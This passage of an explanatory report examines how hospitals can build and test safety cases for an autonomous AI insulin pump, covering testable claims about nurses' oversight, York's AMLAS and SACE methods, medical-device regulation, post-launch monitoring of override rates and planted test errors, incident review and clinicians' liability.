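| 1. Roles are clear: asked separately, the nurse and doctor on any shift name the same person for each action in the authority table | Answers from pairs of staff on day, night and weekend shifts | Each names the other as the person who should propose a tighter glucose target |
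| 2. Nurses catch wrong proposals often enough: they miss no more than 30% of unsuitable ones and accept at least 95% of suitable ones | Simulations with a normal workload and rare planted errors | Nurses miss half of the unsuitable proposals, or reject 29% of the suitable ones |
| 3. Handover is timely: in at least 95% of takeovers, a nurse sets a safe rate before glucose leaves the safe range | Response times from simulations and a supervised introduction, including the slowest at night | The pump gives 30 minutes' warning, but on busy nights nurses often need 35 |
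| 4. Nurses keep their skills: after a year with the pump, they manage insulin by hand as well as before | The same skill check before the pumps arrive and every few months afterwards | Nurses get worse at choosing a safe first rate |
| 5. Staff can stop the pump: any nurse, including temporary staff, can do so within 30 seconds, and it stays stopped until a person restarts it | User tests, and thousands of automated tests of the stop function | A nurse presses "pause" and the pump resumes after ten minutes |

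Nobody can support the fourth claim on the day the pumps arrive, because the evidence takes a year to collect. An accurate safety case would record the claim as open, give the date of the next skill check and name a temporary safeguard, such as regular practice in a simulator.

The second claim would not have protected the patient in the opening scene, because the pump proposed nothing. The first claim would have helped only partly, because assigning someone to propose a tighter target does not show that they will do it. The team would also have to simulate a patient whose target is wrong and count how many nurses notice at the four-hourly check.

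Staff may also know how to stop the pump and still not do it. If stopping it means writing a justification for the unit's manager, a nurse with doubts may wait for the next reading. A timed user test would miss this, so the team needs to ask nurses what would happen to them if they stopped the pump and turned out to be wrong.

### Checking the claim against the numbers

The 30% limit in the second claim must be consistent with the definition of "acceptably safe". Suppose the pump makes two serious wrong proposals in a silent run of 1,000 patient-days, and six of 40 nurses (15%) miss a similar error in a simulator. The best estimate is then 0.3 uncorrected errors per 1,000 patient-days (2 × 15%), well within the limit of one.

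Both figures come from small samples, though. The cautious rows below use the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for each.

| Estimate | Pump errors per 1,000 patient-days | Share that nurses miss | Uncorrected errors per 1,000 patient-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 2 | 15% | 0.3 |
| Cautious, after 1,000 patient-days with two errors | 7.2 | 30% | 2.2 |
| Cautious, after 10,000 patient-days with 20 errors | 3.1 | 30% | 0.9 |

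Using both upper ends at once is deliberately pessimistic, but the middle row is still more than twice the limit, so only the longer run supports the claim with much confidence. A unit that uses the pumps for 3,000 patient-days a year would need more than three years to collect that much data, while ten such units could do it in four months. A single hospital therefore depends on the manufacturer to pool results. It still has to check its own data, because a problem such as a sepsis diagnosis reaching the pump four hours late may occur only there.

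The pump's error rate can be multiplied by the miss rate from the simulator because the simulator measures misses after a pump error has occurred. This is valid only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the pump's real ones.

### "A clinician remains in the loop"

Many safety arguments rest on the much weaker claim that a clinician remains in the loop. This was true all night in the opening scene, because the nurse was beside the bed, could see the trace and could have stopped the pump. The claim is so weak that almost no finding could disprove it, so it gives the patient almost no protection.

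A testable version might read: "On a normal night shift, a nurse with two patients rejects at least 70% of the pump's unsuitable proposals before the dose changes." It specifies the person, the workload, the action, the success rate and the deadline, and a simulation could prove it wrong.

Regulators and reviewers likely keep meeting the weak claim for several reasons. One is that people ask for human oversight, and having a human present is the easiest way to appear to provide it. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* summarises a British call for evidence with 761 respondents, which found that human oversight must be retained and that AI should not replace clinical decision-making. In separate workshops with 78 members of the public, participants treated oversight as a critical condition for using AI. Neither finding specifies how good the oversight has to be.

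Writing "the clinician makes the final decision" also suits both the manufacturer and the hospital, because each can leave it to the other to show that clinicians catch the AI's mistakes. The manufacturer does not control how many patients each nurse has, and the hospital often has no data on how nurses respond to wrong proposals. Laws add to the problem because they tend to require that people *can* oversee an AI, but do not specify how well they must do it.

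### York's methods for the AI and for the whole system

AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning, covers the pump's machine-learning component. Before the developers apply it, someone has to establish the safety requirements for the whole system. The developers then work through six stages. Each stage has an argument pattern, which is a diagram with gaps for that stage's claims, context and evidence. Together, the completed patterns form a safety case for the machine-learning component.

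The last column of this table suggests where human factors evidence could enter.

| AMLAS stage | What developers do for the pump | Human factors evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Define the algorithm's job and the hazards it could contribute to | Task analysis, FRAM model and authority table |
| 2. Requirements | Set how accurate and robust it has to be | Size of dosing error that nurses fail to notice |
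| 3. Data | Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | How late staff record feeds and diagnoses |
| 4. Learning | Train the model and log the trade-offs | Number of false calls that nurses will still answer promptly |
| 5. Verification | Test it on data that the developers have not seen | Clinicians' view of which of its errors would be hard to spot |
| 6. Deployment | Install it and check that it still meets its requirements | Simulations and a supervised introduction |

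The second row matters because nurses are probably more likely to miss a moderate dosing error than an extreme one. If so, the algorithm's requirement should be strictest for moderate errors that could still harm someone. A single figure for overall accuracy would not show whether the algorithm meets that requirement.

The companion method is Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), which York published in 2022. It covers the whole autonomous system in its setting. Its eight stages include describing the operating context, finding hazardous scenarios, defining a safe way of operating, and dealing with situations outside the intended context. For the pump, the description of work-as-done belongs in the operating context, STPA can supply hazardous scenarios, and the authority table helps to define safe operation. Handover tests belong in the stage on situations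 outside the intended context.

SACE therefore has more obvious places for human factors evidence, but a team can complete its stages without collecting much of it. In 2025, Preston and colleagues at York set out to start developing a human-centred framework for establishing what evidence can show that interactions between people and technology are acceptably safe. They describe a project in which a neural network predicted how drivers would take over from an autonomous car. The project's final report called its framework human-centred, and users had helped to evaluate it, but Preston and colleagues concluded that a human-centred approach did not underpin the project as a whole. A prediction of takeover time is useful for the third claim in the pump's safety case, but it does not explain why people respond late.

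### Two manufacturers try out AMLAS

Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, asked whether AMLAS suits healthcare. The lead author worked at NHS Digital. The researchers held three one-hour workshops with each of two manufacturers. One had an AI that acts as a second reader of mammograms. The other had an AI that identifies patients at high risk of needing unplanned care, and the company's own staff then coach those patients.

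Both manufacturers accepted the idea of starting from the safety of the whole system, but in practice judged safety mainly by performance. The mammography company said that "if the model is more accurate with its binary decision it is safer", though it added that safety as a whole involved more than metrics. The other company required that its model miss no cases associated with extreme events such as death, and that it score above 0.80 on area under the curve, which measures how well a model separates high-risk from low-risk patients (guessing scores 0.5). AMLAS prescribes deriving such targets from the safety requirements of the wider system, but neither company explicitly did so.

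A target such as 0.80 can be reasonable but hard to connect with harm, because it does not show which patients the AI misses or whether a clinician would notice. The second company suggested that developers should explain the effects of optimising a particular metric. For example, an AI adjusted to miss fewer patients will usually raise more false alarms.

Laher and colleagues found that AMLAS refers to expert involvement without saying explicitly where clinicians should take part. They wanted clinicians to help assess automation bias and handover in particular, but acknowledged that clinicians' time is hard to get. They also found that AMLAS has no stage after deployment and does not explicitly involve the hospital in deployment.

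The reviewers concluded that AMLAS is appropriate for healthcare if supplementary guidance fills these gaps. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on six hours of workshops, and the programme that developed AMLAS also funded the review. Neither product acted on patients by itself, so the review is less informative about an autonomous pump.

### Who has to do what

A safety case does not replace the legal requirements, although much of the same evidence can serve both.

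| Rule | Who acts | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Manufacturer | Identifying hazards, controlling risks and collecting information after sale | The third edition dates from 2019 |
| DCB0129 | Manufacturer of health IT for the NHS in England | Hazard log and clinical safety case for the product | Mandatory; NHS England has been reviewing it |
| DCB0160 | Organisation that deploys it | Hazard log and clinical safety case for local use | Mandatory; under the same review |
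| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Mainly the manufacturer | Design that lets people oversee a high-risk AI | Does not yet apply to AI in medical devices |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Developer selling in the US | Whether software counts as a medical device | Revised in January 2026 |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Manufacturer selling in the US | Contents of a submission; plans for later changes | Guidance on change plans final since December 2024; broader guidance issued as a draft in January 2025 |

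ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, ranks safe design first among risk controls, followed by protective measures such as alarms, then information and training. A manufacturer that relies mainly on a nurse to check the system has therefore chosen the weakest kind of control, and should explain why nothing stronger was practicable. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as busy staff renewing an override by habit.

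The two English standards divide the work between manufacturer and hospital. The mammography company in the AMLAS review prepared a technical file for device law and a safety case for DCB0129, then asked hospitals to complete DCB0160. An insulin pump connected to the electronic record would probably need all three. The editions that Laher and colleagues cite date from May 2018, so anyone starting work should check whether the review of the standards has produced new ones.

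Both standards were written for software that follows fixed rules. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) points out that neither defines what evidence a team should give about an AI's transparency or changes in its behaviour over time. Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, proposes adding outputs from explanation methods to the existing hazard logs and safety cases, without creating new documents. This would help a safety officer see, for example, that the pump's algorithm relies heavily on a reading that is often late.

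The proposal is conceptual, and its worked example is a simulated sepsis warning system. Explanations would also be poor evidence that clinicians catch errors, because the doctors who wore eye-tracking glasses paid little extra attention to them when the AI's advice was dangerous. But Gigiu includes a check on whether clinicians can use the explanations, and for the pump that check would matter more than the explanations.

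Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. These duties match the second and fifth claims in the pump's safety case fairly well, but the article requires only awareness of over-reliance. That may not be enough, since the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial still did worse when given wrong advice. A manufacturer could meet the wording with a warning and a training module while nurses remained about as likely to confirm a bad dose.

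Under the Act's original timetable, these duties apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as 2 August 2028, so manufacturers should confirm which date is in force. It is also unclear which devices the rules cover. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the Commission has consulted on guidelines for classifying high-risk AI, and that the trade body MedTech Europe fears legal uncertainty for devices that combine fixed rules with AI. The insulin pump is one such device, because it has a hard dose limit outside its learning software.

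American law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. The autonomous pump would not qualify, since it analyses a sensor's signal and acts by itself. For simpler tools, the exemption gives developers a commercial reason to stress that a clinician makes the decision. The exemption depends on whether the clinician is able to review the basis for a recommendation, but a clinician who is able to may not have time.

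The FDA can also authorize some future software changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan, so that the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for each one. But the pump's second claim is based on tests of one version, and nurses may respond differently to the next. The plan should therefore state which changes require new simulations with nurses and which require new tests of the algorithm.

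### The UK's National Commission

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up an independent commission on healthcare AI in September 2025. The National Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), compares one of the main proposals to a learner driver's L-plates. The MHRA would first authorise a new AI product for use under close supervision and tight limits, then grant fuller authorisation once it had performed safely in practice. Monitoring would continue throughout the product's working life.

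Staged authorisation would suit the insulin pump, because some of the most important evidence comes only from use. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the early stage might involve hospitals that can show they are ready for AI, with additional risk controls. But those hospitals would probably have better staffing and more enthusiastic clinicians than most, so the MHRA should also ask for results from ordinary conditions.

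The Commission also wants contracts to set out which risk controls the manufacturer and the hospital will each provide, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". This could help with claims like the pump's third, in which the manufacturer promises 30 minutes' warning and the hospital promises enough nurses to respond in that time. Patients are protected only if both keep their promises.

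The National Commission also recommended that the MHRA advise manufacturers on human factors during development, design and testing. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), England's patient-safety investigator, welcomed this in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). The MHRA could do most good by asking manufacturers for a measured result wherever they rely on a clinician's check.

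The government has since accepted all 44 recommendations, in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 6 October. Acceptance did not change the law. The law firm Burges Salmon summarises the next steps in *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). The MHRA intends to publish draft guidance on change control plans by December 2026 and a detailed implementation plan by spring 2027. Most of the other guidance, including that on usability and human factors, should progress during 2027. So far, the MHRA has committed only to explore staged authorisation. The health bill that Arnold & Porter describe would also allow for a future system in which the MHRA licenses devices directly, with the details left to later regulations.

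A manufacturer preparing a pump for the UK in late 2026 therefore has to meet the existing rules while designing for stricter ones. Human factors evidence collected now is unlikely to be wasted, since the current rules already call for some of it and the new guidance will probably call for more.

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Some safety engineers distrust safety cases altogether. In 2011 Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will notice the evidence that supports this and overlook the rest. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise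 that missed serious dangers.

The same could happen with an insulin pump. Its manufacturer has spent years developing it, the hospital may already have announced the purchase, and the person writing the safety case may report to someone who wants it finished. Paperwork also takes time. One of the two companies in the AMLAS review said its engineers want to deploy models, and that "safety could be considered as additional work". Both companies favoured automating most of the logs that AMLAS requires.

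Defenders of safety cases reply that the alternatives have similar faults. A team can fill in a regulator's checklist just as thoughtlessly, and a checklist is harder for an outsider to challenge because it does not set out the reasoning. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", make them shorter and easier to understand, and have the people who operate the system write them.

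This reply is reasonable, but a short document can be biased too. It probably helps more to write down before the tests begin which findings would defeat a claim. If the team has already agreed that a miss rate of 50% would defeat the second claim, it will find that result harder to explain away. The hospital can also pay someone outside the project to look for counter-evidence, and give them access to the night staff and the raw test results. Leveson herself advised analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe.

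There is little direct evidence on whether writing safety cases prevents accidents, in hospitals or elsewhere, so their value depends heavily on how a team uses them. An assessor can ask which claims the team narrowed or dropped because of its own findings. A team that tested the pump properly should be able to name at least one. For example, it might have planned to give each nurse six pumps, then cut the number to three after the simulations.

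## Monitoring the system in use and learning from incidents

A safety case for the insulin pump rests on tests in which newly trained nurses used one version of the software. A year later, some of those nurses have left, the manufacturer has updated the software, and the nurses who stayed have watched the pump get thousands of doses right. The hospital therefore needs to know whether the claims in the safety case still hold.

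### How the work changes after launch

As nurses come to trust the pump, they also find quicker ways of working. If an override lasts an hour, a nurse may start renewing it on every drug round, until the pump spends whole nights on override. Staff turnover spreads such habits because new nurses learn to use the pump, including the shortcuts, from colleagues. If a fifth of the unit's 80 nurses leave each year, about 29 of the original group will have gone after two years.

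The AI can also get worse without anyone changing it. In Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, a Greek news report, Farhad Abtahi of Sweden's Karolinska Institute explains that most AI medical devices are "locked" after approval and do not learn from new data. Meanwhile, hospitals replace equipment, revise their practice and admit different patients. If the unit switches to a liquid feed with more sugar, an insulin pump that gave the right doses last month may now give too little. An update can fix the dosing but create another problem, for example by moving a button that nurses have learned to press without looking.

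### What to measure

*From Algorithm to Bedside* recommends tracking the model's performance after launch, along with alert burden, override patterns and time to action. For the pump, the unit could start with five measures.

| Measure | How to compute it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Proposals that nurses changed or rejected ÷ proposals they reviewed | It falls if the pump improves, and also if nurses stop checking |
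| Agreement with wrong proposals | Wrong proposals that nurses confirmed ÷ all proposals that later proved wrong | Nobody may look for errors among the confirmed proposals |
| Review time | Median time from opening a proposal to deciding; share of decisions made within three seconds | Experienced nurses are quick, and an open screen may have nobody reading it |
| Unanswered calls | Calls with no response within the time that the safety case allows ÷ all calls | A good average can hide bad nights |
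| Missed test cases | Planted errors that nurses confirmed ÷ planted errors they saw | Nurses may recognise the tests |

The second measure takes the most work. To decide that a proposal was wrong, the unit needs evidence that does not come from the pump, such as a laboratory glucose result or the opinion of a clinician who doesn't know what the nurse decided. It also has to examine a random sample of confirmed proposals, because if it investigates only rejected ones, it will miss the errors nurses confirmed and nurses will appear to have caught every error. But if one proposal in 50 is wrong, a random sample of 200 confirmed proposals will contain about four errors at most, too few to calculate a useful rate.

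The unit should also break down each measure by shift, software version and time since training. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* notes that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital or patient group. In its example of oversight in radiology, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists this problem and incomplete logs among the ways monitoring can fail.

### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

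Suppose nurses overrode 10% of the pump's proposals to change the dosing scale in its first three months, and only 5% a year later. The manufacturer concludes that the pump has improved. That may be true, or the nurses may have stopped checking. These invented figures, for 1,000 proposals in each period, show that both explanations fit:

| | First three months | A year later, if the pump improved | A year later, if checking weakened |
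|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong proposals that nurses rejected | 64 | 16 | 32 |
| Suitable proposals that nurses rejected | 36 | 34 | 18 |
| Override rate | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Share of wrong proposals that nurses confirmed | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Wrong proposals that took effect | 16 | 4 | 48 |

With the same override rate, 12 times as many wrong proposals take effect if checking has weakened. The share of wrong proposals that nurses confirm shows whether it has, and planting errors is the quickest way to estimate that share. Review time doesn't show this, because practised nurses get faster whether or not they still check properly. If nurses confirm ten of 50 planted errors, the true share is probably between 10% and 34% (95% confidence interval). If they confirm 30, it is probably between 45% and 74%.

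Both changes could also happen together. If the pump made only 20 wrong proposals and nurses confirmed 60% of them, 12 would take effect, fewer than the 16 at the start. Patients would be safer for now, but the unit would have lost much of its protection against a bad update.

### Planting test cases among real work

Airports test security staff by inserting false images of weapons among the scans of real bags. A radiology department could run a similar test fairly safely by adding an old scan with a known cancer to the day's list, as long as nobody sends the report to a patient.

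Testing an insulin pump is more dangerous because the false proposal would appear beside a real patient. A software fault could let the wrong dose through, and a nurse who knows about the tests might assume that a real, alarming proposal is one of them. Showing planted proposals on a spare pump, with recorded data from a past patient, avoids both dangers. However, the nurse will then know it is a test and probably check more carefully than usual, so the test would probably underestimate the miss rate. I would start with the spare pump anyway because it is safer for patients, and a high miss rate there would still be informative.

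Planted tests also deceive staff, at least briefly. It is fairer to tell everyone that tests take place, without saying when, and to explain each one as soon as the nurse has made a decision. The unit should report results only for the whole team, because if a manager disciplined a nurse for missing a planted error, other nurses would put their effort into spotting tests.

At a minute each, 100 tests a year would take less than two hours of nursing time, though each one interrupts somebody. But that is only 25 tests a quarter, and if nurses miss five of them, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 7% to 41%. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take almost 300 tests in each period, so hospitals that use the same pump would have to pool their results.

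*Beyond Time Saved* suggests a way to check AI-written clinical notes without deceiving anyone. For about one note in 20, the clinician writes a brief version before reading the AI's, then compares the two. This can reveal omissions that routine review misses, but it doesn't show how carefully the clinician reads the other 19.

### Who keeps watching after launch

Hospitals may seldom monitor AI systems once they are in use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the system after launch. Yesil, a doctor who founded a health AI company, concludes that oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live. That conclusion is too strong, because a hospital may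 have monitoring that a study does not mention, and 12 studies is a small sample.

Evans (2026) notes that the many guidelines and frameworks for developing and evaluating decision-support software give limited coverage to clinicians' involvement. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* looked back at two NHS deployments and found that plans for monitoring and stopping the AI were less complete at launch than the work on procurement and data protection.

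Hospitals can continue to oversee an AI system once it is in use. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an AI agent inside an electronic record, with technical monitoring and live feedback from the clinicians who use it, but says working examples like this are rare. Oversight does not require clinicians to review everything. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 AI coaching conversations, warns that reviewing every message would cause fatigue and errors. It recommends looking for changes that the system's operators have made because of what reviewers found. An assessor could ask a hospital for an example of such a change.

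### Reconstructing an incident

Suppose the septic patient in the opening scene comes to serious harm and the family asks why. By the next afternoon, the manufacturer may have updated the software and another patient may be using the pump, so the unit has to take the pump out of use with its memory intact and block updates. The unit should then save the software version and settings, the data the pump received and when each item arrived, and a record of what staff did on all the equipment around the bed. It also needs a copy of the display, because a log may record the glucose level but not that the screen showed it in a reassuring green.

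Investigators can then work out what the nurse could see and had time to do. All the findings in this table are hypothetical.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Could the nurse see that the target was wrong? | The target was two menus away from the main screen |
| Did anything prompt a check? | No alarm sounded, and no procedure called for one after a new diagnosis |
| Was there time? | Between 22:00 and 02:00, recorded tasks filled 205 of 240 minutes; the rest came in gaps of under five minutes |
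| Would a colleague have acted differently? | Four of five nurses who saw the same screens, without knowing the outcome, thought the pump was working well |

The nurse probably had time to open two menus but had no reason to look. It would therefore be wrong to report only that the nurse was too busy, and the hospital might respond by adding staff who would also see a steady trace and move on.

An investigation that concludes "the clinician should have checked" has stopped too early, because that is true of almost any accident with a clinician nearby and leaves the next nurse in the same position. Investigators have to specify which check, what should have prompted it and what information it required. If they cannot, they have found a fault in the design of the work. BMJ Future Health (2026) argues that keeping a "clinician in the loop" depends on a fragile assumption, since clinicians already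 work at the limits of their time and attention. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the scholar Price to give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles. Such roles would also make it easier to judge after an incident whether a clinician had failed in one.

### A morbidity and mortality review for AI

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they review deaths and complications to learn from them without blaming individuals. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose a similar review for errors and near misses that involve AI. Bedside staff fill in 12 fields, including what the AI produced and what a safe output would have been. Investigators later add technical details, such as the software version and whether existing monitoring should have caught the problem.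 If the logs are missing, reviewers proceed anyway and treat their absence as another weakness to fix.

The field for a safe output is especially useful when the AI gave no output. For the pump, staff could enter "none" as the actual output and "call a doctor to review the target" as the safe output.

Reviewers then classify the event in four parts. Mui and colleagues invented the first example below, which concerns methotrexate, a drug that patients with rheumatoid arthritis normally take once a week. The second example applies their method to the hypothetical pump case.

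| Part | Methotrexate refill | Insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The pill bottle says "daily", and records from the previous clinic give no schedule | A doctor diagnoses sepsis after someone has set the pump's target |
| Mechanism | The AI accepts the bottle's instruction and misses a well-known danger | The diagnosis changes neither the target nor anyone's duties, and the main screen doesn't show the target |
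| Clinical pathway | The AI recommends a refill that could poison the patient | Glucose stays too high for this patient for hours |
| Corrective action | Automatic check of how often the patient takes the drug; pharmacist reviews high-risk refills | Target appears beside the reading; the record prompts a doctor to review it when anyone enters sepsis |

Every action needs an owner, a deadline and a follow-up. For the pump, the unit's lead doctor might check after three months how often someone reviewed the target within an hour of a sepsis diagnosis.

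Nobody has yet tested the method in routine use. Two reviewers classified five invented cases and agreed on all 20 classifications, but both had helped write the proposal. In all five cases the mechanism was a mistake by the AI, and the clinician had not yet acted on it. The examples therefore don't test how well the method handles interactions between clinicians and AI, which is its main purpose. Four of the five sets of remedies include another review by a pharmacist or clinician, which can fail for the same reasons as the first clinician's check.

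Mui and colleagues acknowledge that staff are more likely to report a near miss if they realise that AI played a part. In the opening scene, staff might not realise this because the pump seemed to be working. The unit would also have to search for such cases, for example by reviewing every septic patient's glucose records once a month.

### The HSSIB investigation

National reporting systems also depend on people recognising a problem and taking the time to report it. One example is ambient voice technology, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note or letter. The MHRA received only five reports about these products through its Yellow Card scheme in the 12 months to the beginning of May, according to Health Service Journal figures cited by Patient Safety Learning. The problems included incorrect information and failures to save files. Experts told the journal that many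 providers did not know about the scheme or were too busy to use it, so the low number of reports is poor evidence that the products are safe.

HSSIB has since begun investigating the use of this technology in hospitals, as HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) reported on 6 August. According to HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, the investigation covers adult acute care and examines how the technology has harmed or might harm patients, what the risks are, and how people understand accountability for its safety locally and nationally. HSSIB expects to publish its report in summer 2027.

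Hospitals also need to learn from each other's incidents. When HSSIB examined electronic prescribing, it found that lessons were often shared through informal networks and might never reach other hospitals (*HSSIB's NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks*). Lessons about a fault in an insulin pump could easily fail to reach them too.

### Who takes the blame

If the family in the pump case sued in England, their lawyers would probably find it easier to show that the nurse was negligent than that the pump was defective. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. A product claim requires proof of a defect, which is difficult and expensive with opaque software. Under the main statute, which dates from 1987, courts judge a product as it was when the manufacturer supplied it, so a fault introduced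 by a later update may not count. A claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and the employer can afford to pay.

Lawton and colleagues therefore warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks", held liable for AI errors over which they had little control. The employer usually pays the damages, but only after a finding that the clinician was at fault. In *Accidental injustice*, Fotheringham and Smith similarly expect courts in England and Wales to hold clinicians solely negligent for harm from software defects. These predictions are based on how the law works, not on counts of cases. The Medical Protection Society makes the same argument in a report covered by Developments Today's *AI in Healthcare Raises Liability Concerns*, but it has an interest in the matter because it represents doctors accused of wrongdoing.

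At the second meeting of the UK's National AI Commission, members agreed that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to using AI in healthcare. They discussed clinicians' liability again at the next meeting, and the final recommendations call for contracts that divide the risk controls between manufacturer and hospital.

Australian government guidance, as described in Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*, puts the responsibility more firmly on clinicians, who ultimately remain responsible for confirming that any records or results they act on are accurate and complete. There is a good case for this rule. Patients need someone who can answer for their care, and a doctor who could blame the software might read its output less carefully. The rule is reasonable for an AI-written note because the doctor was at the consultation and can correct it.

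It is much less reasonable for a pump target that the nurse could not see. Lawton and colleagues accept that clinicians should be more comfortable taking on liability when they have "genuine understanding and agency", so the two sides disagree more about how often clinicians are in that position than about the principle. Many hospitals have not written down who is responsible for what. In a survey of 355 doctors and nurses, reported in TechTarget's *Survey*, 27% said their organisation had published a policy on generative AI. Of those, 22% (about 6% of the whole sample) knew of one that set out the responsibilities of clinicians and AI tools.

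The public may blame the hospital more than lawyers expect. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared people's reactions to adverse events with and without AI. Participants held the hospital more responsible when AI was involved than when a physician acted alone, and said they would be more likely to complain or take legal action. These reactions were weaker when the physician had worked interactively with the AI.

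What people say they would do only roughly predicts what they do after a real injury. The results also concern blame for hospitals, so they do not show that clinicians would escape blame. A hospital could wrongly conclude from them that it should put a clinician beside the AI mainly to protect its reputation. That clinician would be the liability sink that Lawton and colleagues describe.

### When to restrict, suspend or withdraw the pump

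Kallur reports that, under the American Medical Association's framework, an AI's clinical authority should be "maintained through demonstrated performance". A hospital therefore needs to decide which results would reduce that authority. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, treats this choice as an open research question, so the thresholds here are only suggestions.

| Response | When to use it | For the pump |
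|---|---|---|
| Restrict | The problem affects one group, setting or function | Nurses confirm every rate change for septic patients |
| Suspend | Serious harm could recur before anyone understands the cause, or the unit can no longer monitor the pump | All patients return to manual insulin while the team investigates |
| Withdraw | Repairs have failed, or patients do no better than with manual care | The unit stops using the pump and tells other hospitals why |

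Rare errors can cluster by chance, even when a system meets its safety limit. The pump's safety case allows one serious uncorrected error per 1,000 patient-days, and the unit uses the pumps for about 250 patient-days a month. If errors occur independently and exactly at that limit, the chance of two or more in a given month is under 3%, but the chance of at least one such month in a year is about 28%. For a much safer pump, with 0.3 errors per 1,000 patient-days, the yearly chance is about 3%. Two errors in a month should therefore trigger an urgent review and tighter limits, and suspension if the errors share a cause that the unit can't control. A single error can justify suspension if it reveals a fault that could immediately affect every pump.

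Returning to the previous version may be enough to fix a bad update, if the manufacturer has kept that possible. The Karolinska researchers have developed a framework called AEGIS for deciding whether to use an update. According to Newsbeast, the four possible decisions are to approve the new version, approve it with conditions, refer it for clinical review or reject it. A separate alarm can prompt a closer review of the version already in use.

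Suspending the pump is itself risky, because nurses who have relied on it for a year would suddenly have to manage insulin by hand. The unit needs enough ordinary pumps, current protocols and staff who have practised doing this. It also needs someone on every shift with the authority to suspend the pump, because a fault that appears overnight must be dealt with before a committee could meet.
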